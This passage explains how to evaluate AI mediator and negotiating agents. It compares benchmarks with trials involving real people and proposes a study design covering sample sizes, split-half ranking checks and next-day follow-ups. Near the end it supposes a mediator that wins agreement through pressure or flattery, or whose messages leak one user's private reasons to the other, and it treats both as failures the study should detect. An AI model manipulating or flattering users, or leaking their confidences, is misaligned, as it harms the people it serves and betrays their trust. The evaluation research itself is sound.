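Participants also ranked ten books themselves. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. If a mediator had the same 61% accuracy for each of two users, and its errors were independent, it would be right about both users' preferences between two books only 37% of the time.

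The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents lacked information about their users. This suggests that a longer or better interview might improve the results more than smarter bargaining would.

Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the bargaining results more than the instructions did. Rerunning markets is a useful compromise between a trial and a simulation, because the preferences come from real people, who have to supply them only once. But an agent in a rerun cannot ask its user a new question.

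### What trials and benchmarks each miss

Benchmarks usually give each user a fixed list of preferences, which can be far from real life, as the sellers in the jersey dispute show. A trial with real people can also reveal whether they trust a mediator enough to confide in it, whereas simulated users have no secrets of their own to protect. Mistakes in a trial also have real consequences, such as someone taking home a book they will never read.

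However, a trial with real preferences has no oracle. Hale and Gratch partly solved this by having people assign points before the dispute, but the points were unstable. A builder using this method could score each agreement twice, once against the points from before the conversation and once against the points from after it. The second score isn't necessarily better, because people may adjust their priorities to feel happier with what they got.

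Trials also lack repetition. The controls in the previous section, such as changing one fact or replacing the mediator halfway through, require running the same game again.

### Testing whether a benchmark predicts results with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A study like this for mediators could use the flight task with assigned preferences, so that the best agreement is known.

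The researchers would choose eight mediators of varied quality, including a program that asks no questions. They would rank the mediators three times in simulation, once with scripted users and once with each of two models playing the users, and publish the rankings before recruiting anyone. Eight is a reasonable minimum. With only five mediators, two rankings would have to match perfectly to be significant at the 5% level in the standard two-sided test. With eight, a rank correlation of about 0.74 is enough.

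Each mediator would then play the same 100 games, each with a different pair of people who would not know which mediator they had. This would take 1,600 participants and, at Yang and Nyarko's rates, $4,800 to $9,600 in payments. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the previous section, each mediator's average would have a standard error of 0.025. With only 25 pairs per mediator, the standard error would be 0.05, and mediators of similar quality could easily swap ranks by chance.

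The researchers would split the human results in half and compare the mediator rankings from each half to see how much agreement to expect. A simulated ranking is as good as the data can show if it matches the human ranking about as well as the two halves match each other. The researchers should also compare the size of the differences between mediators, because a simulator can rank them correctly and still exaggerate a small improvement. Separate results for each group of users would show whether a mediator that does well on average serves some people badly.

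Researchers need to measure leaks differently with real people, who notice things a model might miss. After each game, they could ask Ben why he thinks Ana preferred her flight, and ask the same question of someone who has seen only the final flights. If Ben guesses the hospital more often than that person does, the mediator's messages probably gave it away.

A smaller second part would use friends planning a real outing, with their own calendars and preferences. Each would record a fallback plan before talking to the mediator. A day after the friends accept the mediator's plan, the researchers would ask each of them privately, without the mediator, whether they still prefer the plan to their fallback, and would later check whether they went. A mediator that wins quick acceptances through pressure or flattery should do worse on these two measures than on its agreement rate. If the simulated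 rankings predict the results with assigned preferences but not those from the real outings, the benchmark measures how well a mediator solves the stated problem, and builders would need another test for whether people are glad they followed its advice.
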